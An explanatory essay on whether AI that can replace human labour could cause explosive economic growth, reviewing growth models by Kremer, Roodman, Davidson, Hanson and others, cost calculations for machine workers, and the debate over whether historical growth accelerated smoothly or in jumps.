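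Some changes to the data move the date only slightly. Large adjustments to the ancient figures shift it to 2043 or 2050, and adding estimates back to a million years ago gives 2041 or 2060, depending on how many recent data points the model uses. But when Roodman fitted the same equation to population instead of output, the median date moved to 2175.

The model also fits important parts of the record poorly. Roodman fitted it to the data before each date and then compared its predictions with what followed. In 1820, 1870 and 1913 the economy was larger than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations. Since 1990 growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The long curve fits well partly because it passes between the fast growth of the industrial take-off and the slower growth of the recent period.

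Such extrapolations also have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and, apparently joking, predicted an infinite number of people on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. In October 2026, a month before the predicted date, the world had a little over 8 billion people.

Roodman never expected output to become infinite, because new techniques take time to spread and the Earth receives only so much energy. In another simulation, Roodman let economic activity use up natural resources, and the explosion quickly turned into a collapse. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* concludes that the human economy is unstable over the long run and could surge, crash or do some of each. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another surge if the old pattern continues. Roodman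 posted the technical paper to a public research archive in May 2026, with its original date of June 2020 and the 2047 estimate unchanged.

### How the loop broke

In Kremer's simplest model, population adjusts at once to whatever technology can support. A fuller version limits how fast population can grow, since families can have only so many children. While technology improves slowly, population keeps up and incomes stay low. As the population grows, technology improves faster, until population can no longer keep up and income per person starts to rise.

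Above a certain income, people have fewer children. Kremer mentions several proposed explanations. When wages are higher, parents give up more income to spend time raising children, especially as women's earnings rise. Parents may also choose to have fewer children and give each more education. After this change, called the demographic transition, higher output no longer led to more people. In Kremer's model, the acceleration itself causes the transition, because faster progress makes people rich enough for birth rates to fall.

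Davidson dates the break to around 1880 in the richer countries. Ideas continued to raise output, but the extra output now made people richer instead of more numerous. The rest of the world followed later. According to Roodman, women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1950s and about 2.5 in the late 2010s.

This theory explains why growth has held steady instead of accelerating since about 1900. As in the Jones model, a rising number of researchers was enough to keep growth steady. Davidson writes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that growth could have accelerated only if extra output had produced extra people.

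The theory predicts that without advanced AI, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly as population growth slows, and so will incomes. In 2021 Davidson gave a probability of at least 25 per cent that by 2100 the world economy would be doubling only about every 50 years.

### AI systems in place of extra people

Davidson wrote his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how soon AI might transform the economy and how much to spend on reducing its risks. He argues that AI could restore the feedback loop that the demographic transition broke, in which more ideas lead to more minds looking for ideas. AI systems that were as good as people at finding ideas could design better computers and more efficient software, so that more of them could run on each machine. Their ideas would also increase output, some of which would pay for more computers.

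Davidson's argument requires AI systems that can replace people in most jobs, including advanced research, starting businesses and running factories. Otherwise the remaining human tasks might hold back the whole process.

Davidson illustrates what explosive growth, at 30 per cent a year, would be like. Britain and the United States took about 70 years, from 1880 to 1950, to bring electricity into their homes and factories. At ten times the pace, this would have taken seven years, and the world would have gone from the first commercial mobile phone, which cost about 10,000 dollars, to 3.5 billion smartphone users in four years.

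Davidson thought explosive growth was plausible but not likely, and put the chance that AI would cause it this century at 10 per cent or more. He reached this figure by combining a probability above 30 per cent that human-level AI would arrive early enough with a probability above one-third that explosive growth would follow.

Most economists did not expect anything like this acceleration. In the most thorough survey that Davidson found, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. However, the survey gave them growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI, and few of the experts specialised in such long-range forecasts.

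Davidson published these estimates more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so they are best read as a record of what seemed plausible in 2021. Davidson has since worked mainly on a narrower question, whether AI research could accelerate by itself before the rest of the economy does.

### Why increasing returns matter

Even if the number of AI systems grew faster, economic growth would accelerate only if output rose by a larger percentage than the inputs that produce it, a condition economists call increasing returns.

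Roodman gives an example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In a generation, investment adds one unit to each input, doubling all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills would double output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so it adds four units to each input, taking each from 2 to 6. The ordinary inputs and technology have both tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have gone from 1 to 2 to 4, doubling each time without accelerating.

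Technology usually gets harder to improve, so a realistic calculation must allow for that. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give three arguments for explosive growth, the first of which is about increasing returns. Suppose that AI can do all the work people do, so that investment can increase every input except land and other natural resources. Let γ (the Greek letter gamma) be the elasticity of output to those inputs taken together. Growth accelerates if

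γ + returns to research > 1

To see why, suppose output doubles and society invests it in the same proportions as before. The inputs and the research effort then double too. Doubling the inputs raises output by γ doublings. Doubling the research effort improves technology, and so raises output, by a number of doublings equal to the returns to research. If the two add up to more than 1, output more than doubles, and the next round will be larger still.

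For the returns to research, Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate of 0.32 for the American economy from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who documented how ideas have become harder to find. They also use 0.7 as the elasticity of output to labour in another part of the paper, which leaves 0.3 for machines and other capital. With these figures, it makes a great difference whether investment can add workers:

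| Who does the work | γ | Returns to research | Sum | Output after inputs and research effort double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, whose number is fixed | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.62 | About 1.5 times |
| AI systems that can replace people | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 | About 2.5 times |

The value of 1 for γ is based on a thought experiment. If someone built a second copy of every factory, with the same machines and AI workers, output should double. Shortages of land or energy would make γ smaller, but growth would still accelerate as long as γ stayed above 0.68.

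An AI loop that runs on a fixed stock of computing hardware needs returns above 1, so returns of 0.32 would be far too low. The loop across the whole economy has a lower threshold because output can pay for research and also for more computers, factories and power stations. It is also likely to be slower, since these take time to build.

In the revised version of their paper, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They warn against placing much confidence in this figure because it relies on applying economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. They have since helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

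### Whether more minds produce more ideas

One objection to the theory is that some very populous societies have produced few inventions. Inventors also need schools, freedom to try new methods, contact with foreigners and some hope of profiting from their work. If these conditions matter more than population size, a larger population, whether of people or AI systems, would not necessarily speed up progress.

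Kremer accepts that institutions account for much of the difference between countries, and names India and China as populous countries with low research productivity. But the model doesn't predict that populous countries will be richer, because ideas cross borders. Belgium is rich, Kremer explains, because its skills and institutions let it use technology that people elsewhere invented. The model depends on the total number of people in contact with one another, so the isolated regions test it better than a comparison of modern countries would.

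Kremer also expects good and bad institutions to average out over thousands of years, provided they do not depend on population. In the equation, a bad government lowers g for a time, but population still multiplies g. This answer is reasonable for temporary setbacks but works less well if institutions improved permanently, because g would then have risen together with population and the two effects would be hard to separate. Kremer thinks it plausible that research productivity rose around 1800, when growth began to outpace Roodman's simulations.

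Erdil and Besiroglu agree that institutional theories of growth should make us less sure that adding workers leads to explosive growth, but they find their basic argument persuasive even if population does not explain past growth. An economy that could build its own workers would have increasing returns whatever caused growth in 1800 or in 8000 BCE.

Their case therefore depends less on disputed history, but it also gets less support from history. A good fit between population and growth over 10,000 years shows at most that a feedback loop through human minds once worked. Whether a loop through AI systems would work depends on how fully they can replace people and whether institutions let them. Erdil and Besiroglu regard regulation as a serious obstacle, though they doubt that governments could coordinate it worldwide for long.

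## The case that AI differs because it can take the place of labour

Factories need machines and people. An economy can build more machines whenever it has output to spare, but since birth rates fell, extra output no longer produces extra workers. Steam engines, looms and computers each took over particular tasks, but people moved to the tasks that remained, and human labour still limited how much the economy could produce.

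Those who see AI as a break with the past think it could remove that limit. An AI system that people could move from task to task would also take over the remaining work, and its makers could run as many copies as their hardware allowed. Labour would become an input that investment can increase.

AI that can take the place of labour would restart the old loop between ideas and population and speed it up, because factories could probably build machine workers much faster than families can raise children.

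### What the power loom left for people to do

To make cotton cloth, workers spin raw cotton into yarn and then weave the yarn. Machines transformed spinning first. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795. Weavers, who still worked by hand at home, now had plenty of cheap yarn. Weaving was easy to learn and paid well, and many former spinners took it up.

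The power loom then automated weaving too. One loom could produce more than 10 to 20 hand weavers could, according to Knowable Magazine. Hand weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and they went from earning about twice as much as cotton factory workers to earning 25 per cent less, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*. Yet the cotton industry grew from 1 per cent of the British economy in the early 1780s to at least 7 per cent by 1813.

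The rest of the economy still needed people, but for decades this did little to help the weavers. Cotton factories grew too slowly to employ many of them, and no other industry was booming, especially in Lancashire, where many weavers lived. Some also refused factory jobs because the conditions were dreadful. Hand weavers outnumbered cotton factory workers until 1833.

Acemoglu and Johnson describe two ways automation can still raise the demand for workers. One is that cheaper production creates more work in the steps that machines cannot yet do, as mechanical spinning did for weaving. The other is that new tasks appear, which happened on a large scale only after about 1850.

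Both depend on some tasks being ones that only people can do. Such tasks eventually helped workers, but they also held back growth, because a mill owner who bought ten times as many looms still had to find people to tend and repair them. If machines could do the remaining tasks and any new ones, workers would have no other tasks to move into, and the need for human labour would no longer limit growth.

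In 1817 the economist David Ricardo wrote that no new machinery "entirely supersedes the use of the labor of man". By 1821 he had changed his mind about whether machines always helped workers, probably in part because of the weavers' distress. No machine of his day came close to doing all the work that labour did, but he remarked in a letter that if machinery could, there "would be no demand for labor".

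### From an ultraintelligent machine to machine workers

The idea goes back to Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which describes a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine. Good therefore called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

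Good's argument is about the machine's ability. It leaves out what the machine would cost, how many there would be and who would do the physical work, all of which matter for economic growth. Robin Hanson modelled some of the economics in 2001. In his model, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, intelligent machines are expensive at first and take only the jobs in which they have the greatest advantage over people. Eventually they do most jobs, and growth rises from 4.3 per cent a year to about the rate at which computing capacity improves, which Hanson put at 40 per cent.

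MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) combine the two strands in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect AI systems to speed up research first, including research on robots. They argue that machines have always needed people to work alongside them, so as the stock of machines grew, labour eventually ran short. If AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled workers, industry could extract its own materials, assemble its own robots and build its own factories and power stations.

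In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short public statement on AI and the economy. In the announcement, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, says that societies had decades to adapt to steam, to electricity and to computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, an AI company, at the time.

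The statement itself, a few sentences printed in full in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), is more cautious. The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They do not argue that AI will remove the limit set by human labour. They call for incentives and institutions that would steer AI "in a direction that complements humans", which makes sense only if replacing people is partly a choice.

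Acemoglu signed for that reason. He described the current focus on human-level AI as effectively an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work. The economist John Cochrane mocked the idea that policymakers should steer a technology before they understand it, and said he was glad nobody had done this to the steam engine.

The number of signatures soon approached 2,000, which suggests that many economists now take the possibility of a very large and fast effect seriously. It is weak evidence of how likely they think that effect is, because somebody who gives explosive growth a 5 per cent chance could sign a sentence about what AI "could" do. Axios observes that the organisers won such broad agreement by keeping the text brief and vague.

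### What changes when an economy can build its workers

Suppose that workers receive two-thirds of national income, a proportion known as the labour share, and that the owners of machines and other capital receive the rest. Economists often represent such an economy with the formula

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. If K doubles and L stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26 per cent. To double output, the economy would need eight times as many machines. But if it can double the workers too, then output also doubles.

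The gap widens over time because the economy invests part of each year's output in new machines. For example, an economy with 100 machines and a fixed number of workers might produce output worth 50 machines a year. It invests a fifth of this output, and 5 per cent of its machines wear out each year.

| Machines | Yearly output, measured in machines | New machines | Worn-out machines | Growth of the stock |
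|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 5% |
| 200 | 63 | 12.6 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 283 | 71 | 14.1 | 14.1 | None |

Each additional machine has fewer people to work with and adds less to output, until all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines. After that, only better technology or more people can raise output. If investment could add workers in the same proportion as machines, output would grow as fast as the number of machines, and growth would not fade.

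How fast such an economy could grow depends on what a machine worker costs and earns. Suppose one costs 100,000 dollars to build and earns 60,000 a year after running costs. If its owner reinvests half, that 30,000 dollars pays for three-tenths of another machine worker each year. If a tenth of the machine workers also wear out each year, their number grows by 20 per cent a year. It doubles in just under four years and is about six times as large after ten, without any improvement in technology.

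If some of the machine workers do research that makes new ones cheaper, growth becomes superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises. The stock grows by 30 per cent a year when a new machine worker costs 75,000 dollars, and by 50 per cent a year when the cost has fallen to 50,000.

But growth depends as much on what machine workers earn as on what they cost. If they became so common that each earned only 20,000 dollars a year, reinvesting those earnings would just replace the ones that wore out, and growth would stop.

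MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar calculation with more favourable figures. Their robot costs 100,000 dollars and does the work of somebody paid 50,000 a year. Because it can work almost around the clock, they estimate that it works about five times a person's hours, so its work is worth 250,000 dollars a year. After 25,000 a year in running costs, it pays for itself in less than six months.

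This may be right for the first few robots, but it values every hour at today's wage. Power looms greatly increased the supply of weaving, and the pay for weaving collapsed. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such high returns would last only until the market was saturated. Earnings would fall less if robots spread through every trade at once and the supply of factories, energy and materials grew with them.

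They also consider how long construction takes. If automated factories could build an equal number of new factories in two years, and devoted three-quarters of their capacity to doing so, their number would grow by about 32 per cent a year, doubling about every two and a half years. That rate is just above the usual threshold for explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu turn the question round and ask how cheap a machine worker would have to be for output to grow by more than 30 per cent a year with no technological progress at all. In their model, its cost in dollars must be below

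150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that society invests. If society invests a fifth of its output, the limit is about 15,000 dollars, and if it invests two-fifths, about 40,000.

They estimate that the computing needed to match one worker costs about 15,000 dollars, so an ordinary investment rate would be just enough for explosive growth. But this relies on a best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 basic calculations a second. A higher estimate of 10^16 would raise the cost to 150,000 dollars, and explosive growth would then look unlikely at the hardware prices they used. The 15,000-dollar figure also leaves out robot bodies, and industrial robots cost about 100,000 dollars each. However, they expect computing costs to halve roughly every two and a half years. The model shows that rapid growth does not require increasing returns, but whether it predicts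 such growth can depend on the uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power.

### Breadth, copying and research

The argument combines three properties that a technology can have separately. One is breadth, the range of tasks the technology can do. Without enough breadth, investment eventually reaches work that still needs people.

A workforce can grow faster if its workers are easy to copy. Developers can train an AI system once and then run it in many places, as Erdil and Besiroglu point out, whereas every person needs a separate upbringing and education. Developers can also pick the best system and copy only that one. But each copy needs hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that all the world's computers at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force.

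Whether AI raises the growth rate depends on its ability to do research. AlphaFold, a narrow system built by Google DeepMind, can do one kind of research. Scientists have used it to predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to millions of years of work by experimental researchers. But it cannot run a laboratory or decide which disease to study.

A technology can help with research without creating a strong feedback loop. The Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959, saved time for the Xerox employees working on its successor, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this loop faded almost at once.

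An AI system that could do a wide range of work and be copied cheaply, but could not do research, would produce the steady 20 per cent growth of the first machine-worker example. A system that could do research but no physical work might speed up technological progress enormously, though people would still have to build what it designed.

Copying and research together could greatly increase the amount of research the world does. In early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that improvements in AI were increasing the number of equally capable systems that the same hardware could run about 10-fold each year. Additional hardware increased the number of systems another 2.5-fold, for a total of 25-fold. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. This difference has little effect on total research while AI does only a small share of it, but if AI systems ever did as much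 research as people, the total would grow about 13-fold in the following year at these rates.

To see how much research would fit a century of technological progress into a decade, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Jones model with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, technology improves by

0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

For technology to improve ten times as fast, research effort would first have to jump about 21-fold, rather than tenfold, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. It would then have to grow by 40 per cent a year because ideas get harder to find. Together, these amount to a roughly 600-fold increase over ten years. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort.

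The size of that margin depends on the form of the equation. Some experiments have to happen one after another, and extra researchers cannot help much while everyone waits for a result. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with an alternative in which every tenfold increase in research effort adds the same amount to the rate of progress. The ten-million-fold increase then yields progress of 19.6 per cent a year, which is still above the 15 per cent that would be ten times the recent rate. This calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once that is included. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human researchers, partly because AI systems could design better experiments and replace some of them with simulations.

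### Computers were general too

A computer can also switch from calculating payrolls to forecasting the weather, and copying a program costs almost nothing. If generality and cheap copying were enough to transform growth, computers should have done it already.

The usual answer is that a computer could carry out any procedure, but only after a person had worked it out. Every new use needed programmers, along with managers and staff who reorganised their work around the machine. Computers therefore replaced people at some tasks and created many new tasks for them. An AI system would be different to the extent that it could learn an unfamiliar job from ordinary instructions, as a new employee does, and notice when something had gone wrong. This is a difference of degree, and we could measure it by how much human work it takes to move a system from one job to the next.

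Past predictions in this field are also a reason for caution. Good thought that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, in a passage that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*. Good was right that computers were general machines, but he underestimated how much more an ultraintelligent machine would require.

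### Work that may stay human

Even a highly intelligent AI system needs a robot to lay bricks. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person". Human-controlled machines do much better, and one manufacturer advertises a surgical robot that can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside. This suggests that the main difficulty is controlling the robots, a problem that better AI might solve.

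Cost is the other barrier. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total number ever produced. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the cost of humanoid robots would fall by about 97 per cent if it followed the same pattern and production rose from about 10,000 a year to a billion. The comparison may be too optimistic, since solar panels have no joints or hands to wear out. People would also have to build the first generations of robots, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a gradual start.

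People may insist on human workers for other reasons, such as trust. Patients may want a human doctor, and the law may require a human judge. Erdil and Besiroglu mention rules barring AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless a person supervises it. They doubt such rules would last, and cite England as an example. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial lead by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got machines and blueprints out anyway, and the government eventually gave up.

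The comparison is only partly convincing, because a government can control who sits as a judge much more easily than what leaves the country by ship. But human work of this kind limits growth only if other production depends on it. Audiences may always prefer a human pianist, but that would not slow down a robot factory. If a human inspector had to approve every new power station, however, inspection would be what economists call a weak link, because the number of inspectors could limit overall growth.

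### How uneven the systems are in 2026

AI systems may also fail to replace people because they are good at some things and strangely bad at others. Their progress is often measured by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks they can complete. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that this length of time had been doubling about every seven months on tasks related to machine learning. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated a shorter doubling time of 89 days since 2024 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

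According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the most capable system it had tested by May 2026 had a 50% success rate on tasks of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above that length unreliable because its collection has too few tasks that long. An employer could rarely leave such a system to work alone, since someone would have to check which tasks had failed.

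AI systems can handle only much shorter tasks when they must be more reliable. If a system had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, a 50 per cent success rate on 16-hour tasks would mean 80 per cent on tasks of about 5 hours and 99 per cent on tasks of 14 minutes. In METR's first study, in 2025, the tasks that systems completed 80 per cent of the time were about five times shorter than those they completed half the time, whereas a constant chance of mistakes would make them about three times shorter. One likely reason for the larger gap is that systems fail at some kinds of task even when they are short.

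The same ratio would turn 16 hours into roughly three, although the ratio may have changed as systems improved. Task lengths at the stricter standard of 80 per cent reliability are also rising quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that they were doubling about every four months.

Other tests have become harder to interpret. MacAskill and Moorhouse cited a score of more than 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, as a sign of rapid progress. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test was no longer a good measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI, a research institute, now rates it as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). OpenAI had found that AI systems saw some of the problems during training, which inflates their scores, and that many of the problems they often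 failed had faulty checks that rejected correct answers, which lowers their scores.

These tests mainly cover software and related technical work, with clear goals and quick feedback. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that real researchers also have to choose what to work on, coordinate with other teams and sometimes wait days for a result. The evidence that AI can handle longer tasks is therefore much better than the evidence that it can handle a wider range of them. A system could keep doubling the length of the programming tasks it can complete while people were still needed for most other jobs. It would then resemble the power loom more than Good's last invention.

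## Do the growth figures show steady acceleration or a single jump?

AI can resume a long acceleration in growth only if one occurred. Growth is much faster than it used to be. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the research model) repeats a simple proof of this. Income per person in the United States is about 100 times what people need to avoid starving. At 2 per cent a year, income grows 100-fold in about 230 years. If it had been growing at that rate for much longer, earlier generations would have been too poor to survive.

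The proof leaves open when growth sped up, and whether it did so gradually. At least three readings fit the rough facts:

| Reading | Growth before about 1500 | Growth around the Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth acceleration | Rises slowly, with setbacks, as the world economy gets larger | Continues the earlier rise |
| Separate regimes | Keeps to one rate among foragers and a faster one among farmers | Switches to a third, much faster rate |
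| Single transition | Has no clear trend | Rises once, over a few centuries |

Not all supporters of the explosive growth hypothesis insist that past growth accelerated smoothly. In the Hear This Idea interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu calls it an open question whether industrialization began a new kind of growth or continued an old pattern.

### Hanson's growth regimes

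The best-known account of growth as a series of separate regimes is Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). Hanson fitted two million years of estimated world output with three "modes", which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode, output doubles at regular intervals.

| Regime | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 230,000 years | 0.0003% |
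| Farming | About 900 years | 0.08% |
| Industry, over the past century | About 15 years | 4.7% |
| Industry, once the transition is complete | About 6 years | 12% |

The figures for industry come from Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which estimates that industrial growth was about sixty times as fast as farming growth, implying a doubling time of about 900 years for farming. The figure for foraging is calculated from rough estimates of 10,000 humans two million years ago and 4 million humans ten thousand years ago.

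A whole economy can speed up even if each of its parts grows at a fixed rate. Suppose that farming makes up nearly all of the economy and doubles every 900 years, while a small industrial sector doubles every 15. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by the size of each sector:

| Industry's share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% a year |
| 10% | 0.5% a year |
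| 50% | 2.4% a year |
| 90% | 4.3% a year |

Industry takes nearly a century to go from 10 to 90 per cent of output. On a chart of ten thousand years this looks like a sudden jump, although neither sector's growth rate rose. Hanson's fuller version also allows the sectors to be substitutes or complements. He finds that farming was a substitute for hunting but that industry complemented farming, which made the transition to industry smoother than the transition to farming.

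Hanson then asks what a fourth regime would be like if it resembled the others. Farming output grew about 250 times as fast as foraging output. Industrial output grows 60 times as fast as farming output did, or 150 times once the transition is complete. A further 60-fold speedup would cut industry's doubling time from 15 years to three months, and a 150-fold speedup would cut it from 6 years to about two weeks. Hanson's estimate was "roughly two weeks or less", in a passage quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*. He thought the change could come within a century. Even a "slow" new regime that doubled every two years would double twenty times in forty years, which is more doublings than any regime has had so far.

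These estimates are rough. Two years earlier, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) had suggested that the economy might start doubling every one month to four years, perhaps within the next 50 years. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he projects that it will double every month or faster, after a transition of less than five years. Two past transitions are too few to show how much a third might differ from them. *A note on historical economic growth* accepts that there is no strong reason for the regimes to follow a pattern, but still treats Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess.

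Recent growth has also moved away from the six-year doubling time that Hanson expected industry to approach. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long world output took to double each time since the year 0:

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
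| 1995 | 20 |

The next doubling took more than 20 years. Up to 1975 the list looks like smooth acceleration, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds a long-run trend towards faster growth, though growth in the last half-century has fallen far below it. But Hanson, Christiano and AI Impacts all used estimates by the economist Brad De Long, who combined modern output figures with old population estimates and crude guesses about income. Because they share this source, their agreement doesn't independently confirm the long trend.

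### Where the ancient figures come from

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel went back to the sources of such estimates. He tested whether growth was "hyperbolic" from the start of farming until the twentieth century, meaning that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy. The simplest version of Kremer's model predicts this pattern.

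Garfinkel tried to trace Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE. As far as he could tell, they all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Those 9,600 years make up more than four-fifths of the time between the start of farming and 1700.

The evidence for early acceleration depends heavily on how many people were alive in the year 1. In his comments on Garfinkel's review, Christiano observes that an error of a factor of 1.5 in this figure would matter a great deal, and that the real error could easily be larger. Applying such errors to Kremer's averages shows how much:

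| World population in the year 1 | Growth from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 | Growth from the year 1 to 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer's estimate | 0.037% a year | 0.073% a year |
| 1.5 times Kremer's estimate | 0.041% a year | 0.048% a year |
| Twice Kremer's estimate | 0.044% a year | 0.030% a year |

If Kremer's population estimate is right, growth doubled. If 1.5 times as many people were alive as he estimated, growth hardly changed, and if twice as many were alive, growth slowed down.

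Garfinkel looked for better evidence in other data, including population figures for China and radiocarbon dates. Archaeologists date old charcoal, seeds and bones by their radioactive carbon, and use the number of finds from each period as a rough guide to population. In several regions these counts show bursts of growth, which archaeologists tend to link to the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel thought these bursts fitted separate growth regimes or a messier history at least as well as they fitted a smooth curve.

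Christiano distrusted the method because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind, so the number of finds may grow faster than the population. He also suspected that researchers had dated the start of intensive farming by looking for when growth picked up. Garfinkel conceded that this was possible, and gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon counts are almost useless for deciding between the readings.

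Genetic data was even less helpful. Geneticists can use DNA to estimate a population's "effective size", but this mainly reflects genetic diversity. Another commenter pointed out that if one tribe wiped out another and then multiplied, the number of people could rise while the effective size fell. Garfinkel agreed that such data probably can't show how fast the total population grew.

He also fitted an equation to the standard population estimates up to 1700:

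growth rate = a × P^b

Here P is population, a is a constant, and b corresponds to B in Roodman's model. If b is 0, the growth rate stays constant, and if b is 1, it rises in proportion to population. Garfinkel's estimate of b had a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.5, which rules out 1 but not 0.

Roodman replied that this mostly rejects one speed of acceleration. Growth accelerates whenever b is above 0, and a value of 0.3, well inside Garfinkel's range, would still lead to infinity if nothing else changed. Garfinkel accepted the criticism and added that data this poor should not carry much weight, whatever the result.

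Garfinkel concluded that there was very little evidence for a long hyperbolic trend, and that a single transition fitted the record at least as well. The better datasets were weak evidence against the trend, but he thought economists mostly didn't know how growth behaved before modern times. He leaned towards a single transition partly because farming societies seem to have grown in different ways from modern ones. Based on his reading, he thought China's growth between 200 and 1800 came largely from new crops, newly cleared land and larger markets, and only a little from better machines. If so, Kremer's loop between people and ideas explains less of early growth than one would expect from how closely his model fits the population figures.

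### What remains if the bad data go

Christiano agreed that the figures for the year 1 to 1500 are too noisy to be of much use, but drew a different conclusion. In his view, discarding them removes a piece of evidence for smooth acceleration and also one of the main pieces of evidence against it. That leaves the undisputed rise over tens of thousands of years and the better figures since 1500. He argued that three fixed growth rates fit those later figures very badly because the growth rate kept rising for centuries. In his list, successive doublings after 1570 took 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, whereas at a fixed rate they would all have taken the same time.

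Christiano also thinks smooth acceleration is the simpler theory. A model with three fixed rates needs at least five numbers, one for each rate and one for each of the two dates when the rate changed. Roodman's equation needs only three, apart from the size of the random shocks. A model with more numbers to adjust will usually fit better even if it is wrong, so we should prefer it only if it fits much better.

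Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few hundred years would also produce rising growth after 1500. The figures for those centuries are still guesses for much of the world. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent. The introduction of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which could happen only once, also raised food production in the rest of the world after 1500.

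The figures since 1500 are evidence against a sharp switch between fixed growth rates, but they cannot distinguish smooth acceleration from a single transition that took three or four centuries. This flexibility protects the single-transition theory but also weakens it, because hardly any growth record could contradict a transition that may start at any time, last for centuries and follow any path. Christiano suggests that a theory this vague amounts to the claim that growth sometimes accelerates and may do so again.

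Roodman also objects that Hanson's model, which adds up sectors with fixed growth rates, implies when taken literally that industry already existed two million years ago and took that long to grow large enough to notice. He would prefer a model in which the present state of the economy determines when the next change comes. Garfinkel replied that economists have built such models, including some in which industry overtakes farming once technology is good enough. These models show that a single transition makes theoretical sense, but they don't show that one happened.

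### Whether one jump makes another likely

*A note on historical economic growth* argues that a future explosion in growth is plausible whether past growth accelerated smoothly or went through separate regimes, though the case is somewhat weaker if there were separate regimes. Garfinkel thinks that even someone convinced of separate regimes should put the probability of at least one more jump in growth above 50 per cent, since growth has already jumped twice.

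That estimate doesn't include a date, and the date depends on whether the time between jumps is measured in years or in doublings of output. Two jumps in roughly 12,000 years suggest a chance of less than 2 per cent a century. But Hanson found that each regime multiplied world output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings. Christiano's list has six doublings between 1765 and 1995, and there has probably been another since, so by this count the next jump is nearly due.

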